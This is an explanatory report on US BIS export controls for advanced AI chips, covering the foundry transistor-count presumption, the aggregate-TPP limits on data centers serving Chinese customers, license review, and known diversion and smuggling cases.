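In 2023, BIS told factories to treat the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a warning sign. They had to investigate any such chip before shipping it, whatever the designer said about its performance. BIS later found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the limits in 3A090. NVIDIA's A100 has about 54 billion, so a design with only slightly fewer would not have triggered an investigation.

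The best-known example of the problem involves TSMC. In October 2024, Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. The research firm TechInsights had found the TSMC chip when it took the processor apart. Huawei was already on BIS's Entity List, so TSMC couldn't lawfully make such a chip for it without a license. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

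*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, treats the diversion as evidence that Chinese companies can use shell companies and intermediary designers to evade the controls. In January 2025, alongside the new rule, BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 of them under China and two under Singapore. By then the chips had left the factory, and they were discovered only because an outside laboratory found them in a finished Huawei product.

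### The presumption

The 2025 rule covers logic chips made on a "16/14 nanometer" or newer process, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors. ("16/14 nanometer" is the name of a generation of technology, which BIS defines by reference to a 2016 industry roadmap.) When a factory or packager wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. The second presumption keeps the factory from using License Exception NAC by calling the chip a gaming product.

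The presumption applies only to factories and packagers. A designer that receives its chips and sells them on classifies them by their actual TPP and performance density. The presumption also doesn't apply to finished circuit boards and computers that fall under entries such as 4A090.

A factory or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- an approved or authorized designer states that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it out of 3A090.a
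- the factory packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that its transistor count is below a limit
- an approved packager packages the chip and confirms the same thing

If none of these is available, the factory has to follow the license requirements for a 3A090.a chip, however slow the real chip is.

### Designers whose word BIS accepts

BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Tesla. A data sheet with the TPP and performance density is enough for their chips, and there is no limit on the number of transistors. The factory still relies on the designer's figures, but BIS and other agencies have vetted the designer.

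Other companies can apply if neither they nor their ultimate parents are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The applicant describes its owners and any ties to governments or armed forces, lists the advanced chips it expects to design, gives their performance figures, and agrees to let US officials inspect its premises. A committee of several agencies decides after considering the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion, and its home country's export controls.

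BIS also created a temporary status, "authorized" designer, for companies not yet on the list. To qualify, a company must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which contain many close US allies, and can't have a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. It must also provide information for the factory to pass on to BIS.

This status was to become harder to keep after April 13, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to December 31. After that, a designer counts as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applied on December 1, 2026, would lose the status on May 30, 2027, if BIS hadn't approved it by then. The factory making its chips would then need another way to overcome the presumption.

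### Counting transistors

The 2025 rule gave designers that are neither approved nor authorized the option of having a chip's transistor count confirmed. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes that BIS has a list of approved packagers but no list of approved factories. A factory that does its own packaging in an acceptable country can therefore confirm the count without prior vetting. A separate packager must be on the BIS list, which initially had 24 companies. They include specialists such as Amkor and ASE, as well as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which both make and package chips.

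The factory or packager can estimate the number of transistors on a die from two facts it already has:

approximate transistor count = transistors per mm² × die area in mm²

The first figure is the greatest density the process allows, so the estimate may be well above the true number of transistors. If the estimate is still below the limit, the chip passes. In close cases, the factory or packager can get a more accurate count by running standard design software on the design file. This count must include transistors that do no active work.

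For a chip with several dies, the company adds up the transistor counts of all the advanced logic dies in the final package. Three dies with 15 billion transistors each count as 45 billion. This stops a designer from ordering small dies that each fall under the limit and having a packager combine them. The memory chips in an HBM stack don't count, because they aren't logic.

The limits, in billions of transistors, depend on when the company completes the export:

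| Year of export | Chip with HBM | Chip without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 | Below 30 |
| 2027 | Below 30 | Below 35 |
| 2028 | Below 30 | Not stated |
| 2029 onward | Below 30 | Below 40 |

The rule sets the limit at 35 billion for exports "completed in 2027" and at 40 billion for 2029 and later. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but as written, the limit drops back to 30 billion for that year. A worse error appears in the paragraph that tells factories to presume a chip is controlled if its count is *below* these limits. BIS's explanation of that paragraph uses the word "exceeding" instead, which must be what it meant.

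### Why BIS chose transistors over TPP

BIS wanted figures that the factory or packager could verify. A factory knows its own process, and it either packages the chip itself or can learn from the packager what the package contains. Neither company has to rely on the designer's word for clock speeds or test a chip that may not yet have working software. The independent laboratories in the January 2026 rule have a harder task because they must confirm a chip's theoretical peak performance.

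On any given process, a limit on transistors works as a limit on area. The table uses round figures for the density.

| Transistors per mm² | Area at which the estimate reaches 30 billion |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 1,000 mm² |
| 100 million | 300 mm² |
| 200 million | 150 mm² |

The first row shows roughly the density of the oldest processes the rule covers. A single die can't be much larger than 850 square millimeters, so a single-die chip made on one of these processes will normally pass. On the newest processes, a die smaller than a postage stamp can fail.

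### A harmless chip that fails and a capable one that passes

Suppose a start-up in Chile designs a chip that directs traffic in computer networks. The chip has no matrix units, so its TPP is far too low for 3A090. Its 380 square millimeters of silicon, at 100 million transistors per square millimeter, give an estimate of 38 billion transistors. At that count the chip fails in 2026 and 2027, but if it has no HBM, the same design would pass in 2029. Until then, the start-up would need to become an approved designer, or its factory would have to treat the chip like an H200.

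A much smaller chip can fail for lack of paperwork. If the start-up's chip had 5 billion transistors but was packaged by a company BIS hadn't approved, nobody could give the confirmation the rule requires. Similarly, CSIS says BIS could refuse exports of ordinary 16/14-nanometer chips if the exporter has no reliable statement of their performance.

The opposite error is also possible. The half-size A100 described earlier, which would fall under 3A090.a as a data center chip, would have about 27 billion transistors. If its process could fit 90 million transistors per square millimeter, the chip would fail on the quick estimate of about 37 billion but pass on the more exact count from the design file.

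The H200's processor has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or 198 points of TPP per billion transistors, compared with 92 for the A100. A smaller version with 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,700 if performance shrank in proportion, which is over the 4,800 threshold. BIS wrote that a chip under the transistor limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of most orders a factory receives, but a designer trying to evade the controls could deliberately keep a chip under the transistor limit while exceeding the TPP threshold.

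Even if it passed the count, such a chip couldn't legally ship without restriction, because its TPP would still put it in 3A090.a. A factory that knew this would need a license, but one that didn't know would be relying on the designer, as it did before 2025.

Like a fixed TPP limit, a fixed transistor limit catches more ordinary chips over time, but it also lets more computing power through as designers get more out of each transistor. BIS allowed for the growing number of ordinary chips by raising the limit for chips without HBM, the memory that most large AI chips use. It kept the limit at 30 billion transistors for chips with HBM, but that doesn't fully offset the gains in computing power per transistor.

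### What factories report about designers

Factories that make 3A090.a chips, or chips presumed to be 3A090.a, for authorized designers must report to BIS every quarter. Each report gives the designer's name, address, and contact, along with each chip's product name, model number if known, and quantity sold. Factories don't have to include TPP or transistor counts. They also don't have to report on approved designers, because BIS has already vetted them.

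The factory attaches a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Some test whether the company is real:

- Does it lack a website?
- Does its phone number have a different country code from its address?
- Do public records contradict what it says about its size?

It is a red flag if the customer's owners or senior engineers have links to restricted companies, if the order is too large for a company of its size, or if the customer is paying more than the market price. The factory must resolve each red flag before it ships anything.

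A well-funded front company could rent an office, build a website and easily answer most of these questions. The questions about ownership and staff are harder to evade, but the factory has to find the answers in corporate records that may be incomplete or false. BIS estimated that the rule's changes to reporting and license exceptions would produce 1,704 submissions taking 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each. That seems too little time to trace a designer's owners through several countries. CSIS concludes that factories bear the heaviest compliance burden under the rule and questions whether BIS can enforce it effectively.

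Factories may also go further than BIS requires. The 2025 rule doesn't specify where an approved packager must do its work, but CSIS cites reports that TSMC halted shipments of orders to be packaged in China, even by approved companies.

### What changed in November 2026

Until November 2026, even a Chinese designer, which couldn't become approved or authorized, could use the transistor count. It could have a foreign factory make a chip with 10 billion transistors and an approved packager confirm the number. CSIS had recommended that Chinese designers do this.

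BIS removed that option for many designers in the interim final rule of November 19, which mainly concerns data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely. BIS (2026) announced the rule without mentioning factories. Morrison Foerster explains that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized and that are located, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in certain places. The Korean technology reporter 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, lists these as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. For these designers, a count from the factory or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption.

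| Designer's headquarters and parent | Can apply for approval | Can be authorized | Can use a transistor count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, or an ally in A:1 or A:5 | Yes | Yes, for a limited time | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | No, since November 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No | No, since November 2026 |
| China | No | No | No, since November 2026 |

According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-funded companies from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and dividing designs so that each chip stays under the transistor limit. The smaller version of the H200's processor shows why BIS might worry about this. The change also affects designers who aren't trying to evade the rules. A Singaporean company with a 5-billion-transistor chip for cars now needs BIS's approval, or its factory must comply with the license requirements for a 3A090.a chip. A similar company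 in China has only the license option, with the usual presumption of denial. BIS could examine the actual chip and approve the sale, but a transistor count would no longer keep the chip out of 3A090.a.

Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor count, so 이 expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers to lose business. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. They keep their status, but their confirmation is now worth less to customers in the affected countries.

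The count may matter less for everyone else too. Since BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses worldwide, the license requirement has centered on the same country groups whose designers can no longer use the count. A Chilean designer whose chips go from Taiwan to Chile may not need a license even if the presumption stands. The count would still help if the factory wanted to send that designer's chips to a customer in Malaysia.

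## Adding up computing power in data centers

A company in Beijing can use an AI chip in Malaysia without importing it. It rents time on the chip over the internet, along with time on thousands of others in the same building. A limit on the TPP of each chip does little about this, so BIS has written rules that look at whole data centers. The most recent ones use aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of many chips. For example, 500 H200s and 100 B300s together have:

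(500 × 15,832) + (100 × 60,000) = 13,916,000

BIS has set several thresholds in aggregate TPP. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required advance notice above 253,000,000. The rule of November 19, 2026 requires a license when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and certain other places. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed each threshold.

| Chip | TPP | Chips to exceed 12,000,000 | Chips to exceed 253,000,000 |
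|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 50,682 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 15,981 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 577 | 12,164 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 60,000 | 201 | 4,217 |

At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 758 H200s cost about $23 million and 15,981 cost about $480 million.

By a rough estimate, the lower total is enough to train a large language model in about a month. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so a model the size of Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 757 H200s would finish in about 32 days, and 15,980 would finish in about a day and a half.

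### Approving a data center in advance

BIS first tried vetting data center operators. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User program, extending an older scheme in which BIS approves a foreign company once and exporters can then ship to it without individual licenses. The new program covered nearly everything a data center needs that would otherwise require a license, including AI chips, but excluded "600 series" items, which are military goods.

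Applicants had to tell BIS who owned them, which items they wanted, who their customers were and how they protected their buildings and networks. They also had to accept visits from US officials. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export license exception expanded*, operators had to meet these requirements up front in exchange for fewer license applications later.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's totals

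In January 2025, BIS went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers and smaller quantities. For some of these exceptions, the ultimate consignee, the company receiving the chips, had to certify that it met the conditions, which made it legally responsible. BIS also wanted advance notice of exports above 253,000,000 aggregate TPP, so it would know about very large clusters before anyone built them.

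The rule also used aggregate TPP to control where operators put their chips. According to the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, one class of validated end user with headquarters in a listed group of countries could place no more than 25% of its total AI computing power outside that group. The total included chips that its parents and subsidiaries owned, but only those powerful enough to fall under 3A090.a. A company with 400,000 H200s could have installed up to 100,000 of them outside the group. Some operators also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building data centers in a new one.

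The chipmakers' US trade group, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated" and complained that BIS had prepared it without formally consulting the industry. It also rejected BIS's claim that the rule would leave the vast majority of AI technology unaffected.

BIS dropped the rule before most of these duties began, so it never learned whether consignees' certifications were reliable. A few parts survived the formal rescission in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) lists among them a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

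### The 12,000,000 limit

The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also added a control in § 744.24 of the EAR. An exporter needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there count too. Most of these companies are likely to be Chinese.

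The location of the customer's headquarters matters here, but the data center can be almost anywhere. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) describes the rule as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, but BIS applies it to data centers "wherever located". The main exception is probably the United States, because delivering a chip from one US address to another isn't an export.

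The control covers 3A090 chips (except high-bandwidth memory), the 4A090 computers that contain them, related ".z" products, and associated software and technology. Putting a US chip into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control. The EAR normally don't apply to foreign products that contain only small amounts of controlled US content, but exporters can't rely on that allowance here, according to Morrison Foerster.

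The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese customers can use, not to the size of the data center. An operator with 10,000 H200s has an aggregate TPP of 158 million but stays under the limit if Chinese customers can use no more than 757 of them.

Once an operator exceeds the computing power threshold, its other customers are affected too. The license requirement depends on the data center that will receive the chips, so if an operator rents 800 H200s to Chinese companies, its supplier would apparently need a license even for new chips the operator meant to rent to a Norwegian hospital.

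BIS's wording leaves some doubt about whether to combine the computing power of several customers. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from the listed places, and in another to "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H200s from the same data center. Together they have 15,832,000 aggregate TPP, which is over the limit, but each has only 1,583,200. Morrison Foerster uses the plural "customers" when describing the limit, and a cautious operator would add all of them together.

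Renting by the hour raises a similar problem. TPP is a maximum rate, so it doesn't depend on how long anyone uses the chip. If Chinese customers used 1,500 H200s for twelve hours a day, their daily average would be just under 12,000,000 TPP, but they would have almost twice that during those hours. On the natural reading of the rule, the operator is over the limit.

BIS reviews applications that exceed the limit case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling some of the same chips. For example, a Chinese company that wants to buy B300s faces a presumption of denial, but if it rents them from a data center in Japan, the exporter supplying that data center can get case-by-case review.

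BIS has also licensed far larger quantities for China itself. The 75,000 H200s it approved for Tencent have an aggregate TPP of nearly 1.2 billion, about 99 times the new limit. The limit therefore determines when BIS can review an arrangement, but is a poor guide to how much computing power BIS will let a Chinese company have.

### Linked data centers

An operator could try to stay under the limit by splitting its Chinese business among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

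Consider an operator with three sites, each renting 400 H200s to Chinese customers:

- **Counted separately:** 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 per site, so every site is under the limit.
- **Counted together:** 1,200 × 15,832 = 18,998,400, so the operator is over it.

Cloud companies usually build their networks to move work between sites, so many of them will have to add up the computing power across their sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator could count the two separately only if they were actually separate, and it would lose some of the efficiency that makes cloud computing cheap if it gave up shared workloads.

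The definition is less effective when the customer splits its computing power among operators. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s from each of three unrelated operators, for a total of 2,100, without any operator exceeding the limit. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model across all three, but would matter much less for running a finished model, since each site could handle different users' requests independently. It is unclear whether the customer's own software could make the three sites "linked" data centers, and the operators might not know about one another.

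### When the use changes after the sale

A data center can begin with no Chinese customers and take them on later. BIS treats this change as a new event that can require a license. If the data center starts providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license, even if that party had nothing to do with the original export.

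A Dutch operator might buy 2,000 H200s in 2027 for European customers, then sign up a Chinese company as a customer for 900 of them in 2028. The exporter would not have needed a license under the new control, provided it didn't know of any such plan. The Dutch operator would need one before the Chinese company started using the chips, although it may never have dealt with BIS.

The same thing can happen without a new contract. If a Chinese group buys a Japanese customer that already rents 900 H200s, the customer's ultimate parent changes. BIS's explanation doesn't specifically mention acquisitions, but an operator that checks customers only when they sign up would miss the change.

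### The 90-day deadline for existing services

Some data centers were already over the limit when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

That phrase is vaguer than the usual penalties for breaking export rules. It suggests that BIS would cut off an operator's supply of new chips, which could be a serious threat to a growing cloud company but a much weaker one to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

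It is unclear what a license would authorize in such a case, because the chips arrived years ago, nobody is moving them, and their use hasn't changed. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators had relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions that such services weren't subject to the EAR.

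Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions.

### The exception for recommender systems

The license requirement doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS exempted these systems because it says they don't pose the same national security threat as other uses. The exception could matter a great deal to Chinese companies with large foreign businesses, because choosing videos for hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of computing power.

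The same chip can run recommendations and later train a chatbot, so the exception depends on what the customer does with it. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 2,000 H200s in Ireland, using 1,500 for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If the recommendation work doesn't count, the remaining 500 chips come to 7,916,000 aggregate TPP and the data center is under the limit. If the company moves another 300 chips to the chatbot, the total rises to 12,665,600 and the operator needs a license.

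The operator may have no way to notice. It can see how busy the chips are and how much power they draw, but customers generally expect it not to look inside their programs. Recommender systems have started to use the same kinds of models as chatbots, so even an engineer who could see inside a program might struggle to classify it. Morrison Foerster also asks how the exception interacts with the 90-day deadline for existing services.

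### Who has to know what

An exporter needs a license under the new control only if it has "knowledge" of how the data center will use the chips. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that a use is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately ignores the facts or avoids learning them.

Asking questions doesn't guarantee a true answer, however. The exporter knows the chips, but other companies have most of the remaining facts.

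| Fact | Who knows it directly | How the exporter can find out |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of each chip | The chipmaker | Data sheet |
| Number of chips that Chinese customers can use | The data center operator | The operator's statement or contract |
| Whether sites are linked | The operator | The operator's description of its network |
| Location of a customer's ultimate parent | The customer | The operator's checks and corporate records |
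| Whether a customer rents the chips on to others | The customer | Usually only through the operator |
| Whether the work is a recommender system | The customer | The customer's statement, passed on by the operator |

BIS expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers and anyone from Macau or a D:5 country who directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. The rule also covers indirect access. If an operator in Thailand rents 1,000 H200s to a Singaporean cloud company, which rents them to a firm in Shenzhen, the operator is over the limit even though its only customer is Singaporean. The exporter might see only a Thai buyer with a plausible business plan.

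*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. Under BIS's earlier position, renting out the computing power could have been legal, but sending the chips to China without a license would not have been.

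NVIDIA had reportedly started to set its own conditions, telling foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Revenue is easier to check than who uses which chip, because auditors examine companies' accounts. But NVIDIA's test doesn't limit the total number of chips Chinese customers use. If revenue roughly follows chip use, a company with 100,000 H200s could pass the test while renting 40,000 to Chinese customers, which is more than 50 times BIS's limit. A small company that rented all of its 700 H200s to Chinese customers would fail NVIDIA's test but stay under BIS's limit.

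### Five more countries

The second new control requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even for a single chip and even if no Chinese company will use it. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

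Buyers are excluded if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. In return, the exporter must meet the reporting requirements, as must any company that sends the chips on from another country or transfers them within one. The seller therefore has to report, although the US-headquartered buyer gets the benefit. This reporting should at least give BIS a record of advanced chips going to these five countries without a license, which a plain exemption wouldn't.

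The two controls work independently. The table shows how they apply to a company that buys 1,000 H200s, assuming that it has no other Chinese business and that the exporter knows the facts.

| Buyer and location | H200s that Chinese customers will use | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in Malaysia | 0 | No license, but a report |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | 0 | License for Malaysia |
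| Japanese company in Japan | 500 | No license under either control |
| Japanese company in Japan | 800 | License for remote access |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | 800 | License for remote access |

In the last case, the exclusion for US companies doesn't help, because it applies only to the license requirement for the five countries. An American cloud company with many Chinese customers therefore has to count their chips just as its foreign competitors do. It still has an advantage over a Malaysian company that wants to serve only Malaysian customers, because that company's supplier must apply for a license.

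BIS also warned other governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. This gives a country outside the five a reason to watch its own data centers, since BIS could otherwise add it to that group.

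### Why BIS made the rule

BIS calls the control on remote access "a logical extension of existing controls". A Beijing company's subsidiary in Frankfurt, for example, already needed a license to receive advanced chips, but it could rent the same chips from a German company without one and use them to train the same model. BIS argues that the military and intelligence dangers are similar in both cases, and also lists "algorithmic theft" and "targeted cyber-disruption" among the dangers.

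The argument is strongest for large, long-term rentals, in which the customer can use the chips nearly as freely as an owner. It is weaker for small rentals, which BIS excludes through the 12,000,000 limit. Renting also gives governments and operators control that they lose after a sale, because an operator can end a customer's access within minutes, while chips in a warehouse in Shenzhen are hard to recover.

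BIS issued the rule and has to enforce it, but announced that it had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In Congress, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had been exploiting for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

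### A license for chips, not for rentals

BIS controls rentals indirectly, by requiring a license to ship or transfer a chip when a certain kind of rental will follow. It hasn't declared that giving someone remote access to a chip is an export. Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but doesn't completely reverse it.

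There is a legal reason to add up computing power in data centers. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, argued in June that BIS had no authority to require a license when foreign companies train models on US chips remotely. It supported a bill to add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers. The House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, by an overwhelming majority according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans*.

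If FDD Action is right, BIS has strong legal authority to control new shipments, because the 2018 law clearly covers them. Its authority is weaker over chips that were already abroad and serving Chinese customers. A court might question whether a data center in Kuala Lumpur "exports" anything by continuing to run. A law on remote access would settle that question and also let BIS cover data centers in the United States.

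### Objections and the comment period

BIS put the rule into effect on the day it was published, without first inviting comments. Johnson reports that it relied on the 2018 law to do so. SIA had complained about the lack of consultation on the AI Diffusion Rule, and companies again learned the details only when the text was nearly in force. BIS could answer that advance warning would have let Chinese companies rush to sign contracts and operators to import chips.

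Companies can still ask for changes until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up computing power to be key issues. One likely complaint is that a fixed total, like a fixed limit on single chips, gets stricter with each chip generation. About 26 servers with eight B300s each already exceed the threshold. If BIS doesn't raise it, a data center could eventually exceed it with a few racks, and ordinary business customers would need the same scrutiny as AI developers.

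Another objection is that the control is too narrow. Like TPP, aggregate TPP leaves out memory speed, and the control covers only chips within 3A090. NVIDIA's H20 falls just outside that entry, although it generates text faster than an H100. A data center could apparently rent thousands of H20s to Chinese companies without a license under § 744.24, while 758 H100s would put it over the limit.

The comment period closes about four weeks before operators of existing services need licenses. To help them, BIS would have to read the comments and revise the rule in those four weeks, so the operators will probably have to apply under the current text or reduce their Chinese business before they know whether the limit will stay at 12,000,000.

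## How BIS uses and checks what exporters declare

When a company applies for a license to export chips, BIS has nine days to take the first step. Under BIS's *Part 750*, officials check the classification the company gave and ask for any missing information. They can then approve the application, announce that they intend to deny it, return it because the sale needs no license, or send it to other departments.

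The departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any license application. Defense and State have the most direct interest in AI chips because both concentrate on items controlled for regional stability, and BIS put its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips in the EAR's regional stability provisions.

The declared figures matter most at the start, because they determine which review policy applies. A TPP 1% higher would move an application to sell MI325Xs to China from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. Once an application qualifies for case-by-case review, officials look mainly at how reliable each party is and what US intelligence agencies know about it, so two applications for identical chips can have different outcomes.

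### When departments disagree

Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite the law and the regulation that justify it. If a department sends no recommendation in time, BIS assumes it has no objection. Disagreements go to progressively higher committees.

| Step | Who acts | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
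| Recommendations | Defense, Energy and State | 30 |
| First ruling | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 |
| Appeal | Dissenting department | 5 |
| Second ruling | Advisory Committee on Export Policy, by majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal | Dissenting department | 5 |
| Third ruling | Export Administration Review Board, by majority vote | 11 |
| Appeal to the President | Dissenting department | 5 |

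The steps add up to 90 days, which is also the limit for deciding an application or referring it to the President. Several things pause the 90-day count, so NVIDIA could still complain of more than half a year of review and licensing. They include a delay the applicant agrees to, a request for assurances from a foreign government, and a "pre-license check", in which officials find out whether the buyer is real and reliable. If the buyer or its government prevents that check, BIS takes that into account.

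A specialist at the Defense Department can't escalate an objection alone. An official in a Senate-confirmed post must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign later ones. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly sometimes told staff to approve H200 exports over other departments' objections. Those objections could have lapsed under the ordinary procedure if no senior official appealed within five days.

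### Conditions and refusals

A license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, subject to any conditions BIS adds. The apparent limit of 75,000 chips per supplier and buyer may be one of these conditions. The exporter must tell the buyer about the conditions that apply to the buyer.

Other departments may agree to a sale only because of a condition, so any later change to it matters to them. GAO has urged BIS to consult these departments before changing conditions and to give them all relevant information about applications, according to *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*.

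If BIS plans to deny an application, it sends the company a notice that gives its reasons, as far as national security allows, and describes any changes that would make it reconsider. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the company then has 45 days to appeal.

### Matching shipments to licenses

Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files its details in the Automated Export System. The system returns a transaction number as proof of filing. BIS, US customs and the Census Bureau can see these filings, but the public can't.

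The filing lets officials match a shipment to its authorization. If BIS has licensed 5,000 H200s, officials can add up the filings under that license and see whether more than that number have left the country. For a NAC sale, the system already rejects a filing without BIS's confirmation number.

These filings don't prove what a shipment contains. They record shipments leaving the United States, so a server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia might not appear in them. They also show how many chips a buyer has received over time, which may differ from how many it still has.

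*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes comparing customs filings with purchase orders, carriers' tracking data and the buyer's warehouse records. BIS already has the authority to make these comparisons, but Avellar and Grunewald found it unclear how systematically BIS does so.

### Three kinds of claims

How well BIS can check a declaration depends on where the evidence is.

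| Claim | Example | Where to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications | The chip's TPP is 15,832 | On the chip | TPP is a theoretical peak |
| Quantities | Exports are at most half of US sales | Sales and customs records | Domestic sales leave no customs filing |
| Users and uses | No military user has remote access | At the data center or with its operator | The answer can change after the check |

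Specifications are the easiest to check because they should be the same for every chip of a given model. Besides the laboratory tests before export, BIS can consult data sheets and independent teardowns. A competitor can do the same and report a discrepancy.

BIS has good evidence of how many chips a company exports to China, because customs filings record them. It has weaker evidence of the company's US sales, which determine the 50% cap on those exports. BIS needs the company's own books to count those sales, and it has to trust that the chips stayed in the country. An American reseller could buy 1,000 H200s, raising the seller's export allowance by 500, and later ship the chips abroad.

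BIS can't check a data center's users from Washington. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the chip controls depend on someone being able to verify users and uses and detect diversion, but don't supply the means. Even a truthful declaration can be out of date the next day if the operator signs up a new customer.

### What went wrong in known cases

In the best-known cases, the false or missing information was about who would receive the chips or where they would end up. One example is the Huawei chip that TSMC made for another customer. Another is a Texas criminal case in which Alan Hao Hsu and Hsu's company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to prosecutors, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using shipping papers that misclassified the goods and hid the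 real recipients. Exposing the false papers did not require measuring TPP, because the H100 and H200 are plainly controlled chips.

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men conspired to smuggle chips to China and used dummy servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment they had already shipped there. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, inspectors went to the right building and were still deceived about what was in it.

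The Megaspeed case is less settled. Commerce Department investigators began looking into the Singapore data center company in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. Most of the account comes from unnamed officials, and no charges were public as of December 1, 2026. House Democrats have asked for records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

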